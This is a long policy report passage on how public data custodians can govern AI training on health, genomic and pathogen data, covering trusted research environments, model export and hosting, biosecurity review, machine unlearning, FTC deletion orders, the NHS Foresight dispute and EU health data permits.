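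SACRO-ML suits the fairly small models that most TRE users train. Some of its attacks would take far too much compute for a large model, because they require training many comparison models. Random labels like those of Stibbe and colleagues could be an alternative that needs less compute. The labels hardly affected their model's performance, so a custodian could require them in the model that the developer wants to export.

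Software can't decide how much risk is acceptable, or who should receive the model. Dementias Platform UK, a TRE for dementia research, uses a broader assessment developed in workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson say in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (2025) that every model must meet the platform's governance standards before the platform will consider releasing it. The platform can also host a model securely, or let researchers test it on data held elsewhere. Hotchkiss and colleagues report good early feedback from those involved, but that is weak evidence that the assessment catches risky models.

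### Why a private model can still be dangerous

Differential privacy does little to stop a model from learning dangerous skills from dual-use data, because those skills usually come from patterns across many records. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. The ways mutations help viruses escape immunity may recur across thousands of laboratory measurements, so a model could learn them without memorising any single measurement.

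The noise may weaken a dangerous skill somewhat, but it will also weaken the same skill for vaccine designers, and the definition does not limit what the model can do. If a custodian treated a whole collection of virus experiments as one record, the model would learn almost nothing from the collection, and there would be little point in training on it.

A model trained on pathogen data needs a separate biosecurity review. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest starting with ways someone could misuse the tool. For a model that predicts pathogens' properties, reviewers would ask whether it could identify changes that make a virus more virulent or help it jump between species.

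Carter and Butchello would rate a model as riskier if it learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. The first criterion is especially relevant to governments, because a public custodian might supply unpublished laboratory measurements. Ideally the reviewers would also know where weapons programmes tend to get stuck, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have no access to such experts. They also say that no best practice has been established for rating these models.

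A custodian can make the review more concrete by running an ablation on a hazardous task, such as ranking mutations by their effect on a virus. If the weights may leave, reviewers should also fine-tune a copy before testing it, since anyone who receives the weights could do the same. The detailed results should stay inside, because a list of the model's best predictions could itself be dangerous.

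### What custodians allow now

| Custodian | Training on its data | Taking the trained model out |
|---|---|---|
| UK LLC | Allowed with approval, but researchers can't bring in an existing model | Never |
| Genomics England | Allowed, including with imported models that staff have approved | Never |
| NIH, for generative models and controlled-access genomic data | Allowed if NIH approves the use | Only collaborators who are approved users may have the model, and nobody may keep it after the project closes |
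| UK Biobank | Allowed | Allowed, unless the model could reproduce or replace records of individual volunteers |

UK LLC's policy of 21 May 2026 bans importing or exporting models "under any circumstances", though UK LLC expects to relax the import rule as the risks become clearer. Under the import ban, a developer with a strong general model has to train a new one from scratch, which wastes computing power and probably produces a worse model.

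Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* avoids that problem by letting models in after a review. Test scores and suitable model outputs can leave, but the company won't approve a project that aims to train and export a model. It is reviewing its policy.

NIH lets researchers renew an expiring project to keep using their model. Its notice covers only generative models, although Knolle and colleagues found the most memorisation in a random forest, which is not generative. NIH's *Comment Form* on this temporary rule closed on 16 July 2025, and by March 2026 the agency had also drafted a broader policy on controlled-access data.

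UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets the most permissive rule. Researchers may give a trained model to third parties on whatever terms they think reasonable, and must return its parameters to UK Biobank for others to use. They can't share a model that could retrieve volunteers' records, generate equivalent synthetic ones or otherwise serve as a substitute for the data. This condition covers the right dangers, but the researcher who wants to share the model decides whether the model meets it. UK Biobank would do better to test models itself, especially after people exported volunteers' records from a platform that didn't check outputs.

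### Letting users query a hosted model

A custodian can also keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders send queries, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It can log what people ask, block dangerous requests and cut off a user who breaks the rules. If someone discovers a new attack, the custodian can change the model or switch it off. It can't do either once the weights have left its servers. Removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is difficult even for whoever holds the weights.

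Hosting doesn't stop a model from leaking what it has memorised. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for people who can only send prompts, and membership inference often needs only the model's confidence. The host can make attacks harder by limiting queries and giving less precise answers, such as "high risk" instead of 83.271%. Limiting queries also makes it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

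Carter and Butchello's framework for biological models offers one way to decide who may send queries. It sets looser requirements for using a hosted model than for downloading the weights.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may query it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | General model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
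| 3: medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The host would check a person's email address or phone number and their link to an institution to establish that they are a legitimate user. If users need a reason for access, it might also hold a video call, inspect an identity document and look for publications. If access is for a specific project, it would examine the plans and could contact a colleague who knows about the work.

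These checks favour people at famous universities. Carter and Butchello want criteria flexible enough not to exclude researchers in poorer countries or at new organisations. Hosting the model can also help these researchers, because they don't need their own hardware or the expertise to set it up.

The framework would let some users download even a level 4 model, under a licence that bars them from passing it on. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a ban on exporting weights, which is safer for the most dangerous models because a licence gives the custodian no more control over a copy of the weights than UK Biobank had over downloaded records. Carter and Butchello also mention a safer option, in which users work with the weights on protected machines that prevent downloads.

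*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that universities reward researchers for publishing open weights and that few promotion committees would give the same credit for a restricted release. A laboratory that hosts its own model also takes on maintenance costs that may outlast its grant. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free computing for hosted models. A government custodian has an advantage because it can run one service for many projects and make hosting a condition of access to its data.

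### Should only findings leave?

Some custodians think researchers should take away findings and leave the model behind. This rule is simple to enforce and fits what many people expect when they agree to research. It also protects against attacks nobody has thought of, without requiring staff to understand every new kind of model. EU rules restrict what users may download from secure environments for health data.

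Researchers object that if export bans keep a model from leaving, it may never help a patient. A hospital that wants to predict heart failure needs the model itself, not a paper reporting its accuracy. Smith and colleagues add that the bans prevent other scientists from reproducing results.

A second team could partly address the complaint about reproducibility by getting access to the same environment and rerunning the code there. AMIA (2026), an American association for health informatics, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments, which can be done without exporting anything. Testing the exact model on patients elsewhere is harder, but a platform like the one for dementia research can arrange it without releasing the weights to the public.

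The objection about deployment is stronger. A hospital could query a hosted model, but it would have to send its patients' details too, and the service would have to run around the clock. Most TREs don't offer researchers anything close to that reliability. A health service could build a separate hosting system for clinical use, but it would have to pay for it and take responsibility for failures.

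Findings and models are also harder to separate than a ban implies. Epidemiologists have long published the coefficients of their regressions, and a set of coefficients is a small trained model that another hospital can use. If a custodian already releases 30 coefficients after a check, it has little reason to refuse a slightly larger model that passes strict tests. A model that can generate whole patient histories is riskier, because the tests are still immature and a mistake could expose many people. The custodian could host that model first and consider export later, once people have had a chance to attack it.

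## What can be taken back after training

A custodian that hosts a model can switch it off, but it may also want to undo the rest of the project, for example if the developer broke the rules or new research shows that the data are more dangerous than expected. Revocation means ending a party's access and, as far as possible, undoing what it has already done with the data. A state may want to revoke future access, copies of the data, the trained model, and knowledge people have gained from the work.

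Future access is the easiest to end. NIH's *Implementation Update*, published on 2 April 2025, barred access by institutions in China, Russia and four other countries starting on 4 April. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the ban also ended projects already under way there.

Nobody can take back what people have learned from a dataset. If a team finds that a cheap blood test predicts heart failure, its members will still know that after they lose access, and so will everyone who read their paper. Custodians of health data usually want people to keep and share such knowledge. NIH doesn't restrict commercial products based on knowledge gained in a project, and the European Health Data Space Regulation requires users to make their results public within 18 months of finishing. With dual-use pathogen data, the fact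 that knowledge can't be taken back is a reason for caution before training, because scientists who have seen a model's predictions about a virus will remember some of them.

### What each route lets a custodian end

The times below are rough estimates that assume the custodian has prepared for revocation and nobody has smuggled anything out. No route lets the custodian take back knowledge.

| Route | Future access | Copies of the data | Trained model | How anyone could check |
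|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | New downloads stop within hours, but earlier recipients keep their rights | Beyond recall | Beyond recall | Nobody can; a web search finds only some copies |
| Tiered licensing | Ends within days | Weeks or months, if the licensee cooperates | Weeks or months, if the contract covers it | Signed statement from the licensee, sometimes an audit |
| TRE, model kept inside | Ends within minutes | Within hours, plus time to clear backups | Within hours, plus time to clear backups | Custodian's own logs and storage |
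| TRE, model exported | Ends within minutes | Within hours, plus time to clear backups | Same as tiered licensing | Custodian's logs for the data, signed statement for the model |
| Secure enclave, model kept inside | Ends when the custodian shuts the enclave down or its key expires | Unreadable once the custodian destroys the keys | Unreadable once the custodian destroys the keys | Key records, remote attestation, and inspection of a guarded facility |

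Under a licence, the custodian mostly has to rely on the licensee's statement that the data has been destroyed. The NIDDK Central Repository, a US government store of research data, has the researcher and the institution certify on its *Certificate of Destruction/Disposition* that they have destroyed the data and every copy. A false statement could have legal consequences, but when UK Biobank tried to recall downloaded data, many institutions didn't send a confirmation.

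A custodian that rents a hardware enclave can't unplug the machine, but it can limit its approval to a program that requests a new key every hour and erases the old key and the decrypted data. To revoke access, the custodian refuses the next request. Remote attestation lets it check beforehand that the enclave is running that program.

### One person's withdrawal or a developer's licence

A patient who withdraws from research removes one record from the dataset, but the developer keeps its licence. If a state revokes the licence, that developer loses the right to use any of the dataset, though the custodian keeps the records and may let other developers use them.

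Under the EU regulation, a patient's opt-out applies only to permits approved afterwards. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so an existing project may keep using the record long after the patient opts out. However, the authority can revoke the permit and stop the processing if the developer breaks the rules.

Removing one record from a model is also a different technical problem from removing a dataset. Individuals withdraw one at a time, and their records can be anywhere in the data. A developer can plan for the state revoking a dataset, because the state knows in advance which records that would cover.

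### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove data from a model is to delete the model and train a new one without them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use this as the standard for any other method. Let *M* be the training method, *D* the data that stay, *d* the data to remove and *U* the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

distribution of *U*(*M*(*D* + *d*), *d*) = distribution of *M*(*D*)

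The definition compares distributions because even two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. For the same reason, comparing a model's weights with another model's cannot prove that the first model has unlearned something. The proof has to come from evidence about how the developer made the model, such as a training log or a signed report from an enclave.

A developer can't simply subtract a record's contribution from a trained model, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced. A record used on the first day therefore affects every later step. Differential privacy limits this influence but, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, never reduces it to zero, so training with differential privacy isn't equivalent to removing the record.

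Retraining takes about as much computing as the original training. For the 7-billion-weight model discussed earlier, that would be another 20 days on 64 processors. Removing the sensitive data takes much less computing if the developer used it last. A developer that fine-tuned a general model on government records can delete the fine-tuned version and go back to the copy it saved beforehand. A custodian could make this a condition of access, though the developer would also lose any training it did afterwards.

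### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to retrain with less computation. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. If a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that patient's record. With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on a twentieth of the data.

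Each shard can also be cut into slices. The program adds the slices one at a time and saves a copy of the model before each one, so the developer can restart from the last copy trained without the record.

The savings shrink as withdrawals accumulate. If *K* people are spread at random over *S* shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

*S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*]

With 20 shards, 8 withdrawals affect about 7 shards and 60 affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. Withdrawals by the 158 UK Biobank volunteers who confirmed their wish to withdraw would almost certainly have affected all 20 shards.

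Sharding can also make the model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, the method handled 8 requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder object-recognition test, the method handled 39 requests 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points.

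#### A removable module for each dataset

Sharding suits a state's revocation better than scattered withdrawals, because the developer can put all of a custodian's data in one part. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a language model built this way:

1. Every data owner starts with the same public model and makes a copy of some of its layers.
2. The owner trains the copy on its own data while the public model stays fixed, so that the two learn to work together.
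3. The owner hands over the trained copy, called a module, and keeps the data.
4. A small component called a router decides which modules process each piece of text.

To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its module and the matching entry in the router. This requires no retraining and leaves the other modules unchanged.

Shi and colleagues trained modules on seven collections, including news, computer code and academic papers, which stood in for closed data. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone. It also beat an ordinary model of the same type trained with the same amount of computation and no data restrictions. The researchers used no government records, so a custodian would still need to run its own trial.

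A module is a set of weights that can memorise records. A developer that keeps a copy can restore it after deletion, so deletion is only reliable if the custodian holds the module or can check every place where it runs. A module also doesn't help much when one person withdraws, because the owner would have to retrain it without that person's record.

### Does unlearned material stay gone?

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can use approximate unlearning, the approach that the Open Data Institute used to suppress material from gov.uk. The simplest method reverses the usual training step for the unwanted material,

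*w* ← *w* + *ηg*

so that the model gets worse at predicting it. The developer usually mixes in ordinary training on other data to protect the rest of the model's abilities. Other methods teach the model to refuse questions on the subject or to give different answers.

Unlearning costs far less than retraining, but recent tests show that the material it targets often remains in some form. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 public models that had learned facts about invented writers. Developers had then applied one of eight unlearning methods to each model. Because the writers don't exist, the researchers could compare each model with one that had certainly never learned about them.

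Researchers searched the models' internal calculations for the names that unlearning was meant to remove, when the models' answers no longer contained them. In 85% of the models, the names were easier to find than in the comparison model. On a scale where 0 means no easier to find than in the comparison model and 1 means as easy to find as before unlearning, the median was 0.69. Some of these models had passed the standard tests, which measure only what a model writes.

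Fine-tuning a model on a few of the authors it had been made to forget often brought back facts about the others. How much came back depended on the settings as well as the method. At most 2.5% of the facts returned in good versions of two methods, compared with about 70% and 80% in poor versions.

The internal measurement gave some warning of which models would recover most, but it was little better than guessing at predicting which facts would return. A custodian therefore can't use it to assure a particular patient that their record is gone. It also stopped being reliable once Song and colleagues trained models to score well on it. The score improved, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. For this reason, developers shouldn't know in advance exactly which audit a custodian will use.

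Ordinary conversation can also bring back unlearned material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that over several exchanges, models could often recover knowledge they seemed to have lost when asked a single question. Stronger unlearning appeared to help, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid rather than erasing the knowledge.

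*PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that unlearning also damages a model's other knowledge, and that this damage is smaller for text less like the removed material but doesn't disappear. A hospital model that had unlearned one group of patients' records would need new safety tests before doctors used it again.

Leaving data out from the start works better than trying to make a model unlearn it. *DETER* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which a little fine-tuning undid unlearning, and describes filtering before training as much more durable. Its own method, which suppresses a subject during the original training, made that subject even harder to relearn. Neither approach helps a custodian that has already let a developer train on the data.

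Approximate unlearning is most useful for a hosted model, where users can't fine-tune the weights and the custodian can watch for attempts to recover the material. It could serve as a temporary fix while the developer retrains the model. It is a weak way to revoke data from weights that have already been distributed.

### Ending a contract and checking the result

A contract gives a custodian the legal right to require users to do what it can no longer do itself. NIH's agreement for controlled-access genomic data grants access for one year at a time. NIH can suspend a user immediately for a breach and can end the agreement for any reason with written notice. Users must report a breach within 24 hours, send a detailed account within three working days and cooperate with any investigation.

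When a project closes, users must destroy all copies of the data and anything derived from them. NIH counts generative models as derivatives, so users must destroy their weights too. The agreement's one exception is that an institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data it needs to meet legal or scientific record-keeping rules, but may use it only to support results already produced.

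A right to audit is more useful if the developer has kept good records. The contract could require a list of every model trained on the data, with a hash of each set of weights and a note of who received it. An auditor could then look for those files on the developer's machines. But a hash matches only exact copies, so a developer could avoid a match by changing a single weight.

The random labels that Stibbe and colleagues added to patients' records might help to detect a model that should have been deleted. If the model predicts the labels even slightly better than chance across thousands of patients, that is strong evidence that it was trained on those records. The custodian would have to keep the labels secret and get permission to query the suspect model, and further training might erase the signal.

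### Orders to delete models

A regulator may be able to order a company to delete a model even without a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this to companies it accused of misusing people's data. The law firms Mintz (2024) and Locke Lord (2024) describe five such cases between them.

| Case | Data at issue | What the company had to delete |
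|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data | Any algorithms or equations that came wholly or partly from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos | Models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with the data, within 90 days |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Biometric data | The data and the AI tools built with them |
| X-Mode Social, 2024 | Location data | "Data Products", including models and algorithms |
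| Avast, 2024 | Browsing data | Models and algorithms derived from the data |

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had switched on facial recognition by default while telling users otherwise, and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who called the deletion order "an important course correction", because the FTC had previously let violators keep technology that owed much of its value to the data.

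Outsiders can learn little about whether companies comply with FTC orders. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt when the FTC issued its order, and the agency generally relies on companies to report their own compliance.

A more recent case shows how little such a report may reveal. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai for training facial recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026. In April Clarifai certified that it had deleted 3 million photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The deletion came nearly 12 years after Clarifai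 received the photos, so it couldn't undo whatever customers had already done with the models.

The FTC may also order fewer deletions in future. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among the remedies that "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

A state can't assume that model deletion would be available as a remedy against a developer that got its data lawfully, because the early FTC cases concerned data that companies had allegedly collected unlawfully. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study, notes that regulators and litigants have since sought to use the remedy more widely, and examines which harms it suits. A custodian that may want a model deleted should provide for deletion in the licence.

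The state should also word deletion requirements carefully. Orders that cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data could force a company to destroy a large general-purpose model because of one small dataset, and that risk might deter developers from using the data at all. A licence could instead require them to confine the state's data to a separate module or a final round of fine-tuning, and to delete only that part.

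### What hosting costs the developer

Revocation works best when the custodian hosts the model, because it can then stop queries within minutes and can itself check the deletion. The custodian still can't recall answers users have received, or an imitation model someone trained on those answers.

The same power makes a hosted model a risky investment. A hospital that relies on the heart failure model could lose its forecasts overnight, and a company that built a product on the model could lose its income. Suppose the model earns *r* a year, and there is a chance *q* each year that the custodian switches it off before that year's income arrives. Over *n* years, the expected income is

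*r* × [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)^*n*]

If a start-up spends £2 million on a model that would earn £1 million a year for five years, it can expect to earn £5 million when there is no risk of revocation. A yearly risk of 10% reduces expected earnings to about £3.7 million, and a risk of 30% reduces them to £1.9 million, less than the start-up spent. Investors who can't estimate the risk may assume the worst.

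A custodian can reduce these losses while keeping the weights. It could promise to keep the model running for existing patients for a fixed period, unless the model is dangerous. If it revokes access for reasons that aren't the developer's fault, it could refund fees or pay part of the development cost. Having to pay compensation also gives officials a reason to consider carefully before revoking access, though a custodian with a small budget might leave a risky model running to avoid paying.

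### Safeguards against arbitrary withdrawal

NIH's right to end an agreement for any reason lets it act quickly, but gives a developer little assurance that the agreement will last. An official could use such a clause to punish a critic or favour a competitor, and the developer would struggle to prove it.

The EU regulation sets more limits. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. An authority that finds a breach must notify the user immediately and give it up to four weeks to respond. The authority can then revoke the permit, stop the processing and seek to exclude the user from EU health data for up to five years. It must give reasons and allow a reasonable time to comply. A user that ignores the decision can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

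These rules leave some gaps. A user gets at most four weeks to reply, and there is no minimum. The regulation explicitly requires due process and access to the courts for fines. A developer that loses its permit can complain to a health data authority, possibly the one that made the decision, though the regulation leaves other legal remedies open. A permit can also be revoked only for breaking the rules, so this power wouldn't cover a developer that followed them but whose model turned out to be dangerous.

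A licence for AI training could list the grounds for revocation in advance. These might include a breach, a serious security failure, the loss of the legal basis for using the data, and new evidence that the model could cause serious harm. The custodian would have to state in writing which ground applies and what evidence supports it. If the evidence is classified, a judge or a cleared reviewer could examine it on the developer's behalf.

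Advance notice is harder to arrange, because a dishonest developer could use the time to copy the data. The custodian could suspend access at once for a short fixed period, say 30 days, and hear the developer's side before making a final decision. If the custodian hadn't decided by then, access would resume unless a court extended the suspension. Someone who had no part in the suspension should decide any appeal. A model that endangers the public should stay off until the appeal is over, but if the dispute is about fees or paperwork, existing users should be able to keep using the model.

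## Who may authorise training, and public consent

A project can lose its model if the person who approved the training lacked the authority, even when no data leaks and nobody breaks a contract. Before choosing a technical approach, a custodian has to find out which uses of the data the law allows and who can approve new uses.

### Data collected for one purpose

The central rule is purpose limitation. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't use the data for an incompatible one without fresh authority, such as the person's consent or new legislation. The rule appears in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in the UK's version.

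Both versions treat scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers apply suitable safeguards. A hospital therefore doesn't breach this rule by letting researchers study old records of heart failure. But doctors' duty of confidentiality to patients may still limit such research, and a government order that makes GPs hand over records may restrict those records to a single use. The custodian must satisfy the strictest of these rules.

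The purpose of data use is harder to define when the data is used for training, because one model can do many things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks whether someone who consented to one research project has also agreed to let their data train a general scientific model with unforeseen uses. A custodian could approve the training and each later use of the model separately. That works if the custodian hosts the model, but it is hard to enforce once someone else has the weights.

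### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, is the clearest test of purpose limitation so far. *Foresight* (2022) describes the original version, which was trained on hospital records. Five clinicians reviewed its forecasts for 34 synthetic patients and judged 97% of its top predictions relevant.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London then set out to train a version on patient data from the whole of England. Their lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, argued that a model can help patients with every condition only if its training data includes those conditions. Smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases, as he says in the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

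NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered over 10 billion events from about 57 million people, dated November 2018 to December 2023. Training took place inside NHS England's trusted research environment (TRE). Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The model also stayed inside the TRE, so the technical arrangement was one of the stricter ones in use.

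The dispute was about the GP records, which the NHS began to collect in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists them among 29 datasets and gives the latest approval date as 22 December 2023. The project's title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the expected benefits include screening people for disease and simulating clinical trials of medicines.

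The researchers had a reasonable argument that this was Covid research. The pandemic affected people with every kind of illness, and a model of its indirect effects has to learn about heart disease and cancer. They were also open about the restriction, stating in their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), that the data were available only for Covid-related research. But the same model could predict heart attacks in a year without a pandemic, and at the launch in May 2025 the team said it was exploring how to widen the model's scope.

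### The GPs' objection

Within a month of the launch, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that GP data from the Covid collection were being used to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June that NHS England had agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

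GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, so they can be held to account for what others do with them. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said GPs wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

NHS England replied that GP representatives had reviewed the agreement the project ran under. Baroness Merron, a health minister, gave the dates in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). The GP advisory group considered the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and an independent group reviewed it eight times between 2020 and 2022. Each project then needed approval from the research programme's board, including the NHS representative on it.

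All those reviews took place at least a year before the board approved Foresight. The advisers had therefore considered a general agreement on Covid research, but the minister's answer does not list any occasion when they considered Foresight itself.

The privacy campaign group medConfidential made that gap central to its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It found no mention of Foresight in the published minutes of either advisory group, although NHS England says GP data projects get an extra review. It also accused HDR UK, whose data science centre ran the programme, of acting as if it could do what it liked with the data. The official response is that no project could proceed without the NHS representative's agreement.

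On 12 June, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data considered eight other projects under the same agreement, which gives some evidence of how independent advisers would have judged such projects. According to the minutes, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the group supported four. Most members opposed the other four because Covid wasn't central enough or the purpose was too broad. The minutes therefore show an even split, although medConfidential describes the result as a majority of projects failing.

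The group supported a study of how the pandemic affected stroke and dementia, for example, but not a simulation of how doctors detect and manage disease of the aorta. It also advised NHS England to find out what people would do with any trained models after the projects ended. Foresight was not among the eight. The group might have supported it, but its purpose was at least as broad as some that the group opposed.

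### Where Foresight stands now

The regulator's view is hard to establish. Its investigation report doesn't appear to be public, and in September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when answering a request for it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was responsible for the data, and accepted NHS England's view that the work was Covid research.

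In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the preprint's account of their work before the pause. They had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and tested predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes. They had calculated summary scores but had not yet asked for permission to take these out of the TRE. The preprint also calls for transparent governance, public and professional engagement, and testing in real clinics.

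medConfidential asks how the publicity in 2025 could promise so much when no checked results had left the TRE. This is a fair criticism of NHS England's case study, which says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It is less fair to the launch announcement, which mostly described what the model could do if it worked.

The campaigners also say the preprint contradicts HDR UK's claim that it did not decide who got access. They rely partly on a line telling people who want the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. That is weak evidence, because an office that receives applications does not necessarily decide them. Their point that the GP advisers never considered the model is much stronger.

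According to medConfidential, the project was still paused when the group wrote about the preprint, and nobody had submitted it for a new approval. The group also says a 2026 government direction allowed wider use of the Covid GP records. The direction could give a future project a clearer legal basis, but it isn't evidence that GPs or patients had agreed to the earlier training.

NHS England was more open about OpenSAFELY. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England wrote to GP practices in May 2025 to say the platform would expand beyond Covid research. A similar step for Foresight in 2023 might have delayed the training by some months, but the pause has already lasted much longer.

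### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, the EU regulation whose rules on revoking permits appear above, sets out in law the purposes for which health data may be used. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) notes that the regulation supports using health data, including genomic data, to train and test AI systems. The training has to serve research related to health or care, so a company couldn't use a permit to improve a general chatbot's casual conversation. The regulation also bans some uses, including advertising and decisions about insurance premiums that would harm people.

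Each member state must set up at least one health data access body. A developer applies to that body, explaining what it wants to do, which data it needs and why anonymous data would not be enough. The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application and can take up to three more if the case is complex. If it grants a permit, hospitals and other holders generally have to supply the data.

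The developer then works in a secure environment and can take out only non-personal data, so they can take out a trained model only if its weights do not count as personal data.

The rules for genomic and clinical trial data apply from March 2031, two years after most of the others. Nobody yet knows how often access bodies will meet their deadlines, or how strictly they will judge a request for millions of complete medical histories. By law, they may release only the data that the purpose requires, but a developer can argue that a general medical model requires nearly all of it.

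### Committees and statistical agencies in the United States

NIH's data access committees, made up of government staff, check each request for controlled genomic data against a record of what participants agreed to. Some agreed to any research, and others only to health research or the study of one disease. A model meant to predict many diseases therefore could not be trained on data from people who agreed only to diabetes research.

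This should make decisions fairly predictable, but it hasn't prevented the complaints that led Bloomfield and colleagues to propose deadlines and appeals for their Pathogen Data Board. Delays matter more to a start-up than to a large company, because a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

Statistical agencies face a much stricter limit. When the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects information under a promise to use it only for statistics, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act makes that promise binding. An employee who wilfully discloses protected information can be imprisoned for up to five years.

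The law defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. A model that estimates unemployment in each county fits that definition, but one that helps officials decide whether a particular respondent should lose a benefit does not. A general language model is harder to classify because the agency can't show that everyone will use it only for statistics. The agency could ask respondents for consent to another use, but many might then stop answering its surveys.

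| Decision-maker | Main question | Time to decide | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU health data access body | Is the purpose on the legal list, and does the applicant need these data? | Three months, or up to six | Legal remedies in the member state |
| NIH data access committee | Does the plan match what participants agreed to? | Sometimes months | Appeal is difficult or impossible, according to applicants |
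| US statistical agency | Is the use exclusively statistical? | Set by a common application process | The law requires an appeals process |

The statistical agencies' appeals process comes from the Evidence Act of 2018, which also required the common application process. It shows that an agency can strictly limit the purposes for which data is used and still treat applicants fairly. NIH could also offer appeals without relaxing any participant's terms.

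### When a trained model is personal data

A custodian may have permission to train a model but not to share it. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could get personal data out of it. To judge this, the developer has to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

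The board expects developers to document how they limited personal data in training and how the model withstood attacks such as membership inference. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data can't qualify. A heart failure model that passed strict tests might, though a later attack could change that.

Whether a model contains personal data affects what happens after unlawful training. If it does, a hospital that adopts the model may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, data protection law generally doesn't cover its later use, but a regulator can still punish the original breach. Developers therefore have an incentive to claim anonymity, so the custodian should ask for the test results that support the claim.

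In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority took a different position, arguing that a large language model does not store personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the relationships between them. The board later rejected such a general rule. Its approach fits the evidence on memorisation better, because some models reproduce training records and others show little sign of doing so.

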